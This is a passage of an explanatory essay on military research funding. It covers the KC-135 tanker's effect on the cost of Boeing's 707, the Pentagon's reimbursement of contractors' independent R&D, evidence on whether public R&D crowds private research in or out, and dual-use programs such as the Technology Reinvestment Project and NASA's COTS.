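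Boeing's spending also suggests that the 707 differed greatly from the tanker. In 1957 Vella put Boeing's investment in the airliner at about $185 million, more than eleven times the cost of the prototype and $36 million more than the company's net worth the year before. Some of that may have been the cost of aircraft already in production, but an airliner that reused most of the tanker would hardly have needed so much.

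### What could the tankers have saved?

Aircraft makers describe the savings from repetition with a learning curve, which they also call an improvement curve. On an 80 percent curve, each doubling of output cuts the cost of the latest aircraft to 80 percent of what it was. If the first aircraft costs C, then the aircraft numbered n costs:

C × n^b, where b = log 0.8 ÷ log 2 ≈ −0.32

If the first aircraft costs $10 million, the second costs $8 million, the fourth $6.4 million and the hundredth about $2.3 million.

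Withey found that the industry averaged an 80 percent learning curve, by which he meant that the second half of a production run cost 80 percent as much as the first half. This implies a gentler decline than the usual formula. Boeing achieved a 65 percent curve on the B-47. The government objected that this figure included one-time costs, which make the early aircraft look more expensive relative to the later ones. Withey accepted the figure because the industry average included such costs too. The cost of a C-97 or KC-97, Boeing's propeller-driven transport and tanker, fell from $1,286,000 to $438,000 over four contracts.

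This example uses invented numbers to show how much building tankers first could save on airliners. Suppose the first airliner would cost $10 million to build if Boeing had never made a tanker. On an 80 percent learning curve, the first 100 would cost $327 million, or about $3.3 million each. Now suppose that 40 percent of the airliner's cost is for parts it shares with a tanker, and that Boeing has already built 300 tankers. The workers who make the shared parts start with their 301st set instead of their first. Sets 301 to 400 cost on average 47 percent as much as sets 1 to 100, so Boeing saves $70 million, or $700,000 per airliner. The cost of the unshared parts doesn't change.

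| Saving on the first 100 airliners, $ million | 20% of cost in shared parts | 40% of cost in shared parts | All parts shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tankers built first | 25 | 50 | 126 |
| 300 tankers built first | 35 | 70 | 175 |

The first 707 flew only 16 months after the first KC-135, so the row for 100 tankers is probably closer to what happened than the row for 300. Even in that row, with only a fifth of the cost in shared parts, the saving is larger than the entire cost of the Dash 80. The saving also depends heavily on the fuselage, because every part that Boeing redesigned for the airlines started again at the expensive end of the learning curve.

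Some of the savings went to the Air Force. Boeing delivered tankers until 1965, so the later ones benefited from practice on hundreds of airliners. The learning curve also depends on steady work by the same people. When the government canceled its contracts after the Second World War, Boeing cut its workforce at Wichita from more than 20,000 to about 1,200 and had to recruit and train a new one for the B-47. The long run of tankers also helped the 707 by keeping a trained workforce together.

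### How long did the 707 take to make a profit?

The 707 took years to earn back its cost. According to *The Jet Makers*, a history of the aerospace industry from 1945 to 1972, every successful airliner of the period took "worrisome years to move into the black".

Boeing almost certainly didn't break even on the 707 before the 1960s. According to Vella's figures, the aircraft sold for $4.5 million. To recover $185 million from the 100 it had built by the end of 1959, Boeing would have needed to clear $1.85 million on each, or 41 percent of the price. Over 200 aircraft, it would still have needed to clear about a fifth of the price, and early aircraft are the most expensive to build. Boeing eventually sold 1,010 to civil customers, which reduces the amount needed to about $183,000 each.

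The year the 707 became profitable would depend on how Boeing divided the costs it shared with the tanker. If Boeing charged most of the wing's engineering to the tanker, the 707 would have become profitable sooner on paper. Military sales also covered Boeing's expenses in the meantime. In the first half of 1957, before it had delivered any 707s, Boeing made a profit of $16.5 million on sales of $652 million, which included the first jet tankers.

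### Would there have been a 707 without the tanker?

In 1955 Douglas decided to build the DC-8 without a tanker contract. It also took the risk of skipping the prototype stage. Martin, another aircraft maker, had done the same with an airliner in the 1940s and had to make costly changes during production. In 1957 Douglas's delivery schedule was at least six months behind Boeing's. Pan American ordered both the DC-8 and the 707. Airlines would therefore probably have had a large American jet at around the same time even if the KC-135 had never existed.

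One reason for caution about this comparison is that Douglas may have committed itself only because Boeing had a jet in the air. AirlineRatings says that Douglas "dithered" while Boeing was building the Dash 80, and reported only that its studies were continuing. Another is that Douglas had learned from military work. From 1951 the Air Force had Boeing supply Douglas and Lockheed with drawings, master gauges and training so that they could build B-47s too, and Withey considered the B-47 clearly a prototype for future airliners. Douglas executives, however, acknowledged that little of the company's jet experience applied directly to the DC-8. The DC-8 is good evidence that a firm could launch a jetliner without a tanker contract, but weaker evidence that it could do so without any military jet contracts.

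Boeing was also in a worse position than Douglas to launch an airliner. Douglas had sold airliners since 1934, apart from the war years, and had an unmatched reputation with its customers. Boeing had made money on only one commercial model, the 247. Airlines had turned down its jet when it existed only in a brochure, so Boeing needed a prototype to win them over, and it couldn't afford one until the Korean War. When Allen asked the Air Force to pay for a jet tanker, SAC's needs were "foremost in his mind", according to Vella. Without the prospect of a tanker order, Boeing's board would probably have refused the $15 million, or at least waited.

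Boeing had already tried selling an airliner alongside a military version in 1947, when it brought out the Stratocruiser, based on its C-97 military transport. According to *The Jet Makers*, the military structure helped but was also a handicap, because civil use and new safety rules required expensive changes. Boeing lost $13.5 million on the 56 Stratocruisers it sold, but more than made up the loss by selling C-97s to the Air Force.

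Unlike Boeing, Convair, part of General Dynamics, had no tanker to help cover the costs of its 880 and 990 jets, and it lost heavily on them. Lockheed had built B-47s and designed a better tanker than Boeing's, but it chose to build the Electra, a turboprop airliner, and also lost heavily. It's hard to say how much a tanker order would have helped either company. *The Jet Makers* lists many other reasons why airliners lost money, including poor timing and a market too small for all the firms that entered it.

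The tanker contract came too late to pay for the prototype. By Withey's estimate, Boeing's early start gave SAC a jet tanker two years sooner. Without its bomber contracts and the hope of a tanker contract, though, Boeing probably would not have built a jet airliner in the 1950s. Once the tanker was in production, it made the 707 cheaper to build and gave Boeing enough income to wait for the airliner to become profitable. Airline passengers would probably have been flying on jets by about 1960 anyway, but more of those jets would have been Douglas's.

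## How does the Pentagon pay for research that contractors choose themselves?

Defense contractors can spread the cost of ordinary research they choose themselves over their military business every year. Boeing once tried to do much the same with its jet prototype, but a judge refused because he considered the aircraft a lasting asset. The Department of Defense reimburses contractors about $4 billion to $5 billion a year for this independent research and development (IR&D), according to *Defense Science and Technology* (2020), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. These payments grew by about 12 percent a year on average from 2014 to 2018, while the department's own science and technology budget grew by about 5 percent.

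The Pentagon pays for independent research and development (IR&D) through contractors' overhead and sets no objectives for it. When the Pentagon wants particular research, it awards a research contract and states the objectives.

### How a project becomes a government cost

The firm first picks a project. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Independent research and development and bid and proposal costs* (2026) allows four kinds of work: basic research, applied research, development, and studies of possible new systems. The firm can't count work as independent research if a contract requires it or a grant pays for it, because the government would then pay for it twice. The work doesn't need a military purpose. Development, for example, covers the design and testing of any "potential new product or service".

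The firm then records each project's cost in a separate account, as required by Cost Accounting Standard 420, one of the federal bookkeeping rules for large contractors. It adds up these costs and spreads the total over all the work of the profit center that did the research, usually in the same way as general expenses such as legal and accounting staff. If a project clearly benefits another profit center, that center bears the cost.

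Next, a large contractor forecasts its overhead, including IR&D, and negotiates the rates it will use to price new contracts with a contracting officer. Within six months of the end of its financial year, it reports what it actually spent. Auditors may examine the figures, and the officer then settles the final rates, sometimes years later. On a cost-reimbursement contract, the final rates determine what the government pays. On an ordinary fixed-price contract, only the forecast matters, because it helps set the price.

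The Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement's *Independent research and development and bid and proposal costs* sets extra conditions for larger contractors, those that charged more than $11 million of IR&D and bid-writing costs to certain defense contracts in the previous year. They must enter each project in a government database, update the entry at least once a year and report when the project ends. An audit official told GAO that costs are automatically unallowable if the firm misses any of these steps.

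The Supplement also caps what such a firm can recover. Suppose it spends I on IR&D, defense contracts bear a share s of its costs, and its chief executive determines that a fraction u of the IR&D spending will advance the department's needs. The department then pays no more than the smaller of two amounts:

s × I or u × I

### A worked example

Suppose a sensor maker has a single profit center, with $600 million of costs on cost-reimbursement defense contracts and $400 million on commercial products. It spends $50 million on three IR&D projects, which adds 5 percent to the cost of both lines of business.

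| $ million | IR&D cost | Defense contracts bear 60% | Commercial products bear 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile seeker | 30 | 18 | 12 |
| Chip for military and civilian radios | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Navigation unit for delivery trucks | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Total | 50 | 30 | 20 |

The firm's chief executive determines that the missile seeker and the chip, which cost $40 million together, will advance the Defense Department's needs. The defense contracts' share of the cost of all three projects is $30 million, and the firm recovers all of it because it is less than $40 million. That includes $6 million for a truck navigation unit that the chief executive did not count as useful to the department. The commercial side of the business pays $12 million of the seeker's cost, so each side subsidizes the other.

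If the firm had spent $30 million on truck navigation and $20 million on the other two projects, the cap would have cut its recovery to $20 million. The cap therefore limits the department's total payment to the cost of the useful projects, but the department can still pay for part of a purely commercial one. The cap affects defense specialists most. A firm with 95 percent of its costs on defense contracts reaches the cap once more than 5 percent of its IR&D is of no use to the department, while a firm with 20 percent reaches it only when more than 80 percent is of no use, although its recovery is smaller to begin with.

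The Pentagon's share also depends on how the company is organized. If truck products had their own profit center, the whole $10 million would be charged to that center, and the Pentagon would pay none of it. IR&D money is therefore most likely to reach a commercial product when the same unit makes both military and civilian goods.

Recovery also depends on the mix of contracts. Suppose $200 million of the firm's defense work is at fixed prices already agreed and the other $400 million is cost-reimbursement work. If the firm raises its IR&D spending by $10 million, its rate rises by one percentage point, and it recovers $4 million more on the cost-reimbursement work. It recovers nothing more on the fixed-price work until it prices new contracts at the higher rate.

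The firm may sell all three products. The Regulation's section on IR&D sets no condition on who owns or sells the results. The government gets certain rights to inventions that contractors make under its contracts, but IR&D is by definition work that no contract requires. Defense purchasing rules also treat development charged entirely to overhead as done at private expense, even when the government pays 60 percent of the overhead. The sensor maker can patent the navigation unit and keep the revenue from selling it. It can also sell the seeker to the Pentagon and limit what the department may pass on to a rival. Export controls and secrecy rules still apply.

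A firm generally can't charge the government for independent research and development (IR&D) it did in earlier years. The Federal Acquisition Regulation makes an exception for a firm that developed a product at its own risk and expected to recover the cost through the selling price. To qualify, the firm must have had no government business at the time, or must have charged IR&D to government contracts only by spreading a product's development cost over sales of that product. This prevents a firm from recovering the same cost first through overhead and then through the price.

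### From ceilings to the chief executive's judgment

The government has attached conditions to this money for about 80 years and has changed them over time. In the late 1960s critics in Congress, including Senator William Proxmire, objected that the Pentagon was paying for research it had not ordered. Congress limited the payments for fiscal 1970 to 93 percent of the planned amount. A law passed in 1970 then required companies that received more than $2 million a year to negotiate a ceiling with the department in advance and to bear any spending above it. The agreements could include only projects with "a potential relationship to military function or operation", in the wording GAO gives. Critics attacked the scheme again at congressional hearings in 1975, but it survived.

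In 1991 Congress loosened the test. The department could now limit payment to work of "potential interest" to it, but it could not infringe on a contractor's freedom to choose which technologies to pursue. The department's rules listed seven acceptable aims. Some were military, such as better weapons or cheaper upkeep, but others included American industrial competitiveness, dual-use technology and environmental protection. A truck navigation unit could plausibly have met one or two of these aims, so the test probably excluded little commercial work.

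The government also ended the ceilings, and from fiscal 1996 it allowed IR&D costs in full if they were reasonable and the firm had allocated them properly, as the Department of Defense (1999) recorded when it updated its rules. Companies no longer paid the full cost of research above a ceiling, though that alone doesn't show that they did more of it.

During the 1990s the Pentagon cut back its technical meetings with industry, partly to protect contractors' independence, and in 2010 it acknowledged that it did not know enough about their research projects. In 2016 it began requiring major contractors to discuss each new project with one of its officials before starting work. It dropped the requirement in 2018 after contractors complained about the burden.

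Congress moved in the opposite direction in 2016, when it let a contractor's chief executive decide whether a project was useful. The department did not put this into its rules until January 2023, when the Department of Defense's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2023) removed the seven aims and the contracting officer's duty to decide whether a project was of potential interest. The department had proposed that contractors submit a statement of the chief executive's decision, but it dropped this after companies objected, because the law did not require one. It also noted that only 31 contractors had made 99 percent of the entries in the database of IR&D projects.

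### What the auditors found

Government negotiators rarely reject much IR&D spending. GAO reports that in rate settlements from October 2014 to February 2020, officials questioned about $630 million of the $14.4 billion that nine contractors forecast. They removed $202 million, or 1.4 percent of the forecast, and often dropped their other objections after contractors supplied more documents. These figures exclude later audits of actual spending, which may have removed more. The rules also allow nearly any reasonable research, so a low rejection rate is unsurprising.

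GAO had two reviewers independently classify each of more than 440 research projects completed between 2014 and 2018, then agree on a result. They classified 67 percent as incremental, meaning low-risk work intended for products in the near future, and 14 percent as disruptive, meaning work with a higher risk of failure but a possible breakthrough. They couldn't classify the other 19 percent because the contractors' descriptions had too little detail.

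About 17 percent of the IR&D projects that the reviewers could classify were disruptive. This is close to the share at innovative commercial companies, which GAO had earlier found spend about 20 percent of their research money on disruptive work. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the first counts projects and the second measures money. Critics can still cite the IR&D figures as evidence that it pays for minor improvements.

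GAO also compared all 2,242 projects completed in 2018 with the department's ten priorities for new technology, such as hypersonic weapons and artificial intelligence, and found that 38 percent matched. The other projects were not necessarily commercial. Contractors told GAO that many of the priorities involved immature technology, while they also had to meet the Pentagon's existing needs, and that the Army had its own priorities that were not on the list. In its conclusion, GAO wrote that almost 40 percent of IR&D funding matched the priorities, but it had counted projects, not dollars, because it considered the cost data unreliable.

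The cost data were unreliable partly because many completed projects had an estimated cost of $1. Contractors had to enter an estimate but did not have to report the final cost. Because the database was unclassified, contractors also left out secret or commercially sensitive details. Few officials used it. Excluding searches by the database's own staff, the Air Force made more than 55 percent of the searches in 2019. The department and the armed services did not review IR&D when they planned their own research, and GAO found no sign of it in four recent strategy documents. A 1999 instruction required the department to consider contractors' research in its planning, but the 2014 version dropped the requirement.

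GAO recommended that the department review the projects every year and consider collecting better data. In 2021, officials endorsed new database fields for cost, research category and type of innovation, according to GAO's *Defense Science and Technology*, the web page that tracks these recommendations. As of the page's latest entry, in July 2023, the recommendation for an annual review was still open, and officials expected to issue a revised instruction by that December.

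### Is it a good use of public money?

Supporters of IR&D argue that contractors see openings that officials miss. An engineer who thinks a satellite antenna could fold into a smaller space doesn't have to persuade an official to write a contract for it. L3Harris used IR&D to develop compact antennas for small satellites, and Raytheon used it for the gallium nitride chips in its latest radars. GAO chose these as examples of success, so they show that research chosen by contractors can produce things the Pentagon wants, but not how often it does.

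The Pentagon is the main or only customer for many contractors, so they try to develop what it will want to buy next. They also have an incentive to limit their spending, because a firm with high overhead must charge more and may lose the next competition. That incentive is weaker when a firm has no serious rival.

Opponents say that public money helps pay for products that firms own and sell. In the example, the navigation unit costs its maker $4 million instead of the $10 million that a rival with no defense contracts would pay. The Pentagon gets neither a share of the sales nor the right to have another company make the unit. But a firm that sells mainly to the Pentagon has little reason to develop civilian goods, and a civilian division with its own profit center pays for its own research. Purely commercial products therefore probably account for a small part of the $4 billion to $5 billion.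 The data GAO examined can't confirm this, because they lack reliable costs and don't link projects to later sales.

The best-supported objection is that the department has known too little about the research it pays for. It risks paying for the same research twice, through overhead and through a research contract, and it can't tell whether the money would do more good in its own contracts. Better records would help without giving officials control over which projects contractors choose. But contractors told GAO they doubted the department would use more data for planning and suspected it would use the data to audit them.

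### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The rewrite of the federal purchasing rules that President Trump ordered in April 2025 has so far barely changed the rules on IR&D. Bloomberg Law's *FAR Rewrite Upends R&D Rules, Keeps Most Tax and Cost Provisions* (2025) found that that summer's revisions had cut a fifth of the Regulation's words but kept most rules on costs. Since February 1, 2026, Pentagon contracting officers have used a shorter version of the cost rules under the department's *Class Deviation*. It keeps the $11 million threshold, the reporting duty and the cap on recovery. The shorter version is interim until the government completes formal rulemaking. According to the SBA Office of Advocacy's list, the first four proposed rules did not cover the part on costs.

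Congress made a bigger change by reducing the number of firms that must follow the cost rules. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 exempts "nontraditional" defense contractors, broadly firms that have had no defense contract under the full Cost Accounting Standards for at least a year. According to McCarter & English's *A Field Guide To NDC Status* (2026), the exemption took effect when the act became law and applies to contracts of any size, though the Pentagon had not updated its own rules five months later. The department can waive the exemption, according to *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

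The act also raised the threshold for full coverage by the Standards to $100 million, according to Forvis Mazars' *2026 NDAA Potentially Historic Changes for NDCs* (2026), so more firms should qualify as nontraditional. An exempt firm can still recover the cost of its research through its prices. It presumably no longer has to report its IR&D projects or have its chief executive judge them, because those are conditions for claiming IR&D as a cost.

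The Senate's version of the act would have gone further by treating any firm as nontraditional, however much it sold to the Pentagon, if it charged less than $1.1 million a year in IR&D and bid costs to cost-reimbursement contracts, according to Washington Technology's *Expanded ‘non-traditional’ contractor definition dropped from final NDAA* (2025). A large contractor could have avoided the cost rules by giving up most of its IR&D reimbursement. Congress dropped the provision from the final act.

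A Pentagon memorandum of September 14, 2026 calls for much narrower use of the Cost Accounting Standards and more reliance on commercial accounting, according to Holland & Knight's *DOW Memo Signals Major Push Toward Commercial Accounting* (2026). The memo also restates the April executive order's preference for fixed-price contracts. Some of this depends on rules that officials have yet to write. If they write them, the Pentagon will pay for more IR&D through negotiated prices and less through audited overhead. Competition could then limit how much research cost a firm passes on. But the department would probably know even less about the research, because ordinary fixed-price contracts don't count toward the $11 million reporting threshold. A contractor that moved enough of its work to such contracts would no longer have to report its projects.

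## Does government research money make firms spend more of their own, or less?

When the Pentagon reimburses research that a contractor chose itself, it rarely knows whether the firm would have paid for the work anyway. The same question applies to all public research funding for firms, and economists have tried to answer it with data on whole industries and thousands of companies. The more careful recent studies mostly find that public money leads firms to spend more of their own. The size of the effect varies widely and seems to depend on how the government awards the money.

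### Crowding in and crowding out

Public funding crowds in private research if it leads firms to spend more of their own money on research, and crowds it out if it leads them to spend less. Suppose a firm plans to spend $10 million of its own and then wins a $2 million research contract. If it raises its own spending to $10.5 million, the contract has crowded in $500,000. If it cuts its spending to $9 million, the contract has crowded out $1 million, although total research still rises to $11 million. If it cuts its spending to $8 million, total research stays at $10 million, and the public has paid for research the firm would have funded itself.

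Government research money could have either effect. A contract can encourage a firm to spend more by paying for a laboratory that makes its next project cheaper, or by raising hopes of large production orders, as the prospect of a tanker contract did for Boeing. But a firm has a limited number of good engineers, and those who work on the contract have to leave other projects. If a whole industry hires from the same small pool, public money may also push up salaries, so research budgets grow without any increase in research.

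It is hard to tell which effect dominates because governments tend to fund firms that were going to invest anyway. Suppose two sensor makers each spend $10 million a year on research. One has a promising new chip and plans to spend $15 million next year, while the other plans no change. The government gives the first firm a $3 million contract because of the chip, and the firm then spends only $14 million of its own money. An economist would find that the contractor spent $4 million more than its rival and $4 million more than the year before, and could conclude that the contract crowded in private spending. In fact, the firm spent $1 million less than it would have without the contract.

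The error can also go in the opposite direction. Governments often pay for research that firms neglect because it is unprofitable, so the firms they fund may look reluctant to invest. Figures for a firm's own spending usually include IR&D, which the government partly reimburses.

### Estimates for industries and firms

In 1983, Levy and Terleckyj used national data to make an early estimate for the United States. According to Knott (2025), in *Has Corporate Science Really Declined*, they found that each dollar of federal research contracted to industry stimulated 27 cents of private research. Federal money for universities and other laboratories had no statistically significant effect on private spending.

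David, Hall and Toole (1999), in *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?*, reviewed 35 years of studies of this question and called the findings "ambivalent". Of the 33 results they compared, 11 showed crowding out, meaning that firms spent less of their own money. Crowding out appeared in 9 of the 19 results for firms or smaller units, but in only 2 of the 14 for industries or countries. Industry data can pick up spillovers, such as a rival that learns from a contractor's work and invests more. They can also mislead, because a promising field attracts public and private money at the same time. David and his co-authors complained that researchers had rarely made clear what change in funding they were comparing with what alternative.

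Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, tried to find such an experiment in defense budgets. They used data on industries across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and on individual French firms, and related private research spending to earlier government funding. Because governments tend to pick promising recipients, they used the funding predicted by changes in defense research instead of the funding each industry actually received. When a country rearms, its aerospace industry gets a lot of new research money and its textile industry gets very little, because of a foreign threat and not because aircraft research has become more promising.

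They found crowding in. On average, a 10 percent increase in government-funded research led to a 5 to 6 percent increase in privately funded research. The ratio of these percentages, called the elasticity, is 0.5 to 0.6. An elasticity of zero would mean that public money had no effect on firms' own research spending, and a negative one would mean crowding out.

An elasticity says nothing about dollars until one knows how much a firm already spends. If G is the firm's government-funded research, P is its own and e is the elasticity, each extra public dollar brings in:

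e × P ÷ G

The table applies the lower estimate, 0.5, to three invented firms.

| $ million | Even split | Defense specialist | Mostly commercial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-funded research | 20 | 80 | 5 |
| Firm's own research | 20 | 20 | 100 |
| Government adds 10% | 2 | 8 | 0.5 |
| Firm adds 5% | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Own money per extra public dollar | $0.50 | $0.13 | $10 |

The figure in the last column is implausible, because a half-million-dollar contract will not persuade a commercial firm to spend another $5 million. The estimate is an average that fails for firms with very little public funding. It is more plausible for firms that do a good deal of both publicly and privately funded research. Levy and Terleckyj's 27 cents would match an elasticity of 0.5 if firms spent 54 cents of their own for each public dollar.

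An earlier version of the Moretti study also looked at research staff and wages, and its results suggested that firms hired more researchers and did not merely pay them more. A harder problem is that rearmament brings orders for weapons as well as research money. If aircraft makers invest more because they expect to sell more aircraft, the estimated effect of research money includes part of the effect of those orders. The effect of funding research alone could therefore be smaller.

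### Prizes, follow-on orders and open topics

Firms spend some of their own money trying to win the next contract. In a design and technical competition, an agency describes what it needs, and firms compete on the quality of their proposals, which they often prepare at their own expense. Using data on large American companies from 1979 to 1984, the economist Frank Lichtenberg estimated in 1988 that an extra dollar of contracts awarded through competition led firms to spend about 54 cents more on their own research. Contracts awarded without competition did not have this effect. A firm that already knows it will get the work has less reason to pay for research to win it.

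The later orders a firm hopes to win may be worth far more than its first contract. The KC-135, which began as a small stopgap order, is an extreme case. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that research contracts raise private investment because they can lead to later orders without competition. This is consistent with Lichtenberg's result if firms compete hard for the first contract to get those later orders. Cioaca's Duke University dissertation (2025) examines the same implicit promise of production contracts, using data on $4.2 trillion of federal procurement.

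*Innovation for hire* (2020), an archival study of federal contractors, found that their research spending rises with federal sales, but no more than it does with private sales. If this is right, government contracts would increase a firm's research only when they add to its total sales, and a firm that gives up a commercial order for a government one of the same size would do about as much research as before.

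Howell and her co-authors had an unusually good way to separate an award's effect from the quality of the winning firm. They studied the Air Force's part of the Small Business Innovation Research program, which makes research awards to small firms. The Air Force's conventional competitions ask for something specific, such as a replacement for the silver paint on advanced aircraft. In 2018 it added open competitions, in which a firm could propose any technology it thought the Air Force might need.

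In both kinds of competition, three evaluators scored each proposal separately, and the available money determined how many won. A firm that just made the cutoff is probably very similar to one that just missed it, so any later difference between them should come from the award. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design. It fails if evaluators can raise favored firms above the cutoff, but that would have been difficult here, since 81 percent of applicants had at least one score that conflicted with the final result, as when a losing firm beat a winner on one criterion.

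The main sample was 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an award from the program. The study followed them until January 2023. The averages below come from dividing each effect by its reported size relative to the sample average.

| Later outcome | Average for the sample | Effect of winning an open award |
|---|---|---|
| Military contract outside the program | About 17% | +11.4 points |
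| Venture capital investment | About 7% | +12 points |
| A patent | About 11% | +8.9 points |
| A patent drawing on an unusually wide range of fields | About 4% | +7 points |

Winning a conventional award improved none of these outcomes. It only made a firm more likely to win further awards from the same program, an effect open awards did not have. The size of the awards can't explain the difference, because a first-stage open award was worth less, at about $50,000 compared with about $150,000 for a conventional one. Howell and her co-authors think an open award helped a start-up show investors that a large military customer was interested in a product the start-up was already developing for private buyers.

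Open competitions also attracted different firms, more often based in places like Silicon Valley, which could have made openness look more effective than it was. But the positive effects appeared even among firms that had applied to conventional competitions before, and conventional awards increased patenting when the topic was less specific. The design of the competition therefore seems to matter apart from which firms apply.

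The study covered young or small firms and did not measure their research spending. Venture capital is private money, but a start-up may spend it on sales staff instead of research. The study is good evidence that a loosely specified award can help a firm build a commercial business, but weaker evidence on how much of its own money the firm spends on research. It also provides little evidence about a company the size of Boeing.

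### Have spinoffs faded?

Even if public money increases private research, that research may not lead to commercial products. *Beyond Spinoff* (1992) called spinoff an expensive way to support industry and argued that people had generalized about it from an unusual period. After the Second World War, the US military paid for a large share of the world's research in fields such as electronics, and American firms had few foreign rivals. In 1962 the US government bought essentially all the integrated circuits that American firms made, but by 1968 it bought little more than a third. Once commercial customers dominated such markets, the military adopted commercial technology more often than commercial firms adopted military technology.

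The economists Robin Cowan and Dominique Foray gave a more general reason in 1995. When a technology is new, nobody knows which designs will work, and military and civilian users have the same basic questions. An armed service can try many designs, and civilian firms learn from its failures as well as its successes. As the technology matures, each group settles on a design that suits it. Research then focuses on refining those designs, and a change that improves a bomber may be useless to an airline. Spillovers from military research should therefore be largest early on and shrink over time.

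The IBM and Boeing cases fit this quite well. Core memory was still new when SAGE funded it, and the tanker and the 707 started from one layout but soon needed different fuselages. But two cases are a weak test, and both are famous partly because the spinoff succeeded.

More recent figures also suggest that defense contractors have fallen behind commercial firms, which would leave them with less to offer commercial customers. Howell and her co-authors found that the largest contractors had merged into far fewer companies and that the quality of their inventions had fallen relative to the private sector, even as their profits and assets grew. In a summary for the Cato Institute, they date the defense sector's relative decline to the early 1990s.

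There are several replies to this argument. A relative decline may mean only that commercial research grew faster. Technologies mature separately, so military research on a new one can again be useful elsewhere. Cowan and Foray's argument concerns shared designs, but a contract can also help a commercial product by covering overhead, providing cash or improving the firm's reputation with investors. The open Air Force awards show that a defense program could still promote commercial innovation in the late 2010s, though mostly by backing firms that already had civilian products in mind.

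The evidence from Moretti and his co-authors shows that defense research still raised private research long after the 1950s, but some of that private research may have been aimed at the next defense contract, which makes the evidence a weaker reply than it first appears. Government funding can lead a firm to spend more on its own research without producing any spinoffs. A firm can also cut its own research and still produce a spinoff by selling what the government paid for.

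### More research or more rivalry?

Most of these estimates concern the total research done by a firm or an industry. They include Levy and Terleckyj's 27 cents, most of the studies that David and his co-authors reviewed, and Moretti's elasticity. Moretti and his co-authors also found that government-funded research in one country raised private research in the same industry abroad. Foreign firms may have been learning from the new work or trying not to fall behind, and spending totals can't distinguish the two.

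Lichtenberg's study comes closest to rivalry, because firms spent the money to beat each other to a contract. Economists often model such contests by assuming that each firm's chance of winning equals its share of everyone's spending. If n identical firms compete for a prize worth V, each spends:

V × (n − 1) ÷ n²

In the model, two firms competing for a contract worth $100 million in profit would spend $25 million each on research, and four would spend $18.75 million each. Total research spending rises from $50 million to $75 million even though each firm spends less, so a larger total does not necessarily mean that any one firm is competing harder. If the winner alone could also sell a commercial version worth another $100 million, every firm would spend twice as much.

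None of these studies measured racing directly. Their data cover dollars, patents, contracts and investments, but not how fast firms worked or which tests they skipped, so the estimates are weak evidence of how carefully AI labs would work under a similar contract. A firm that spends an extra $10 million on research might use the money to test a product for another year or to release it a year sooner.

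## What happens when an agency wants its contractor to sell to others?

Most of the contracts in those studies paid for something the government wanted and left any commercial sales to the firm. Some agencies have instead counted on other customers from the start. Outside sales spread a rocket company's fixed costs just as they spread a contractor's overhead. Suppose those costs are $300 million a year and each rocket costs another $30 million. If the company's only customer is an agency that buys four launches a year, it needs $105 million per launch to break even. If other customers buy eight more, it needs $55 million.

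Outside customers also keep the company in business when the agency isn't buying launches. If Congress cancels the agency's launches for a year, a company with eight other customers can still cover its costs at $67.5 million a launch. Without those customers, it has to lay off its engineers unless the agency pays it $300 million while receiving no launches.

Outside sales help the agency only if other customers want something close to what it wants and the company passes on some of the savings. The company has little reason to share them if the agency can't buy elsewhere. In the 1990s the Pentagon struggled to find products that suited both itself and other customers. NASA, the US space agency, later found one in SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, but it now has few other suppliers.

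### The Technology Reinvestment Project

The Pentagon's dual-use programs of the 1980s paid for advances in chips and computing, but some manufacturers built separate production lines for the military versions, so the Pentagon gained little from commercial volume. The Technology Reinvestment Project, which the Clinton administration launched in 1993, tried to avoid this by funding only technology that could also sell commercially. The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) ran it. According to Issues in Science and Technology, applicants had to compete in teams, pay at least half of a project's cost and show that the technology could survive commercially within five years without more federal money. Over time, teams put in $1.33 for each of the program's dollars, so the program paid about 43 percent of the total.

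An infrared sensor project shows how commercial sales could help the military. Existing night-vision sensors needed cooling units that made them too expensive to give to most soldiers. Loral and six other firms shared an $11.5 million project to develop a cheap sensor that needed no cooling, according to *Technology Reinvestment Project*, a GAO official's testimony to the Senate (Cooper 1995). The firms hoped that also selling it for firefighting and traffic monitoring would lower the price enough for the Army to afford it.

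A project's commercial and defense aims could also conflict. Hi-Shear Technology, which did pyrotechnic work for space and defense customers, joined the program to develop tools for freeing people from crashed cars. The Pentagon was to benefit because the project would give pyrotechnics experts work. Hi-Shear then chose a different technology for one of the tools, and ARPA cut the project's funding by $254,000. By 1995 the firm was selling two metal cutters, but it had moved away from the Pentagon's purpose in funding the project.

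The program awarded nearly $1 billion in three rounds, according to SSTI, a nonprofit that follows public technology programs. A Pentagon review of 112 of its 133 technology development projects found benefits at several levels, though the Pentagon was judging its own program. A history by the Potomac Institute warns that its statistics on the program "do not support any real measures of success or failure". Critics said firms would have done the research anyway. Many recipients volunteered that the grant had only sped up an investment they were already planning, which suggests the critics were partly right.

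Congress lost patience mainly because it doubted the program's military value. GAO examined 11 randomly chosen projects and found that six clearly aimed at military needs, while five served them only indirectly. The program's supporters also had different goals. Some hoped to strengthen American firms against foreign competition, while labor and peace groups hoped to replace lost defense jobs. President Clinton called the program "Operation Restore Jobs", although the officials who ran it never saw it as a jobs program.

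In September 1994 Congress required the Pentagon to involve the armed services fully in choosing projects. In April 1995 it required service representatives to form a majority on the selection panels, and the program's funding shrank. A new program replaced it at the start of fiscal 1997. Each service then ran its own projects and paid half of the government's share, according to Laser Focus World's *Dual-use technology is still big business*. Firms still paid half of the total, so each service paid a quarter of the cost of its own projects, which gave it a reason to choose technology it expected to use.

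The program helped firms develop products, but no civilian agency promised to buy them. In the 1960s, the Pentagon and NASA had done more for integrated circuits by guaranteeing a market at premium prices.

### How NASA paid for a cargo service

In 2005, NASA set aside $500 million over five years for private companies to develop a way to supply the International Space Station after the Space Shuttle retired. *Commercial Orbital Transportation Services* (Hackler, 2014), NASA's history of the program of the same name, describes how the agency tried to act as an investor. NASA used Space Act agreements instead of procurement contracts because, legally, it was not yet buying anything. It planned to buy cargo flights later, under a separate contract.

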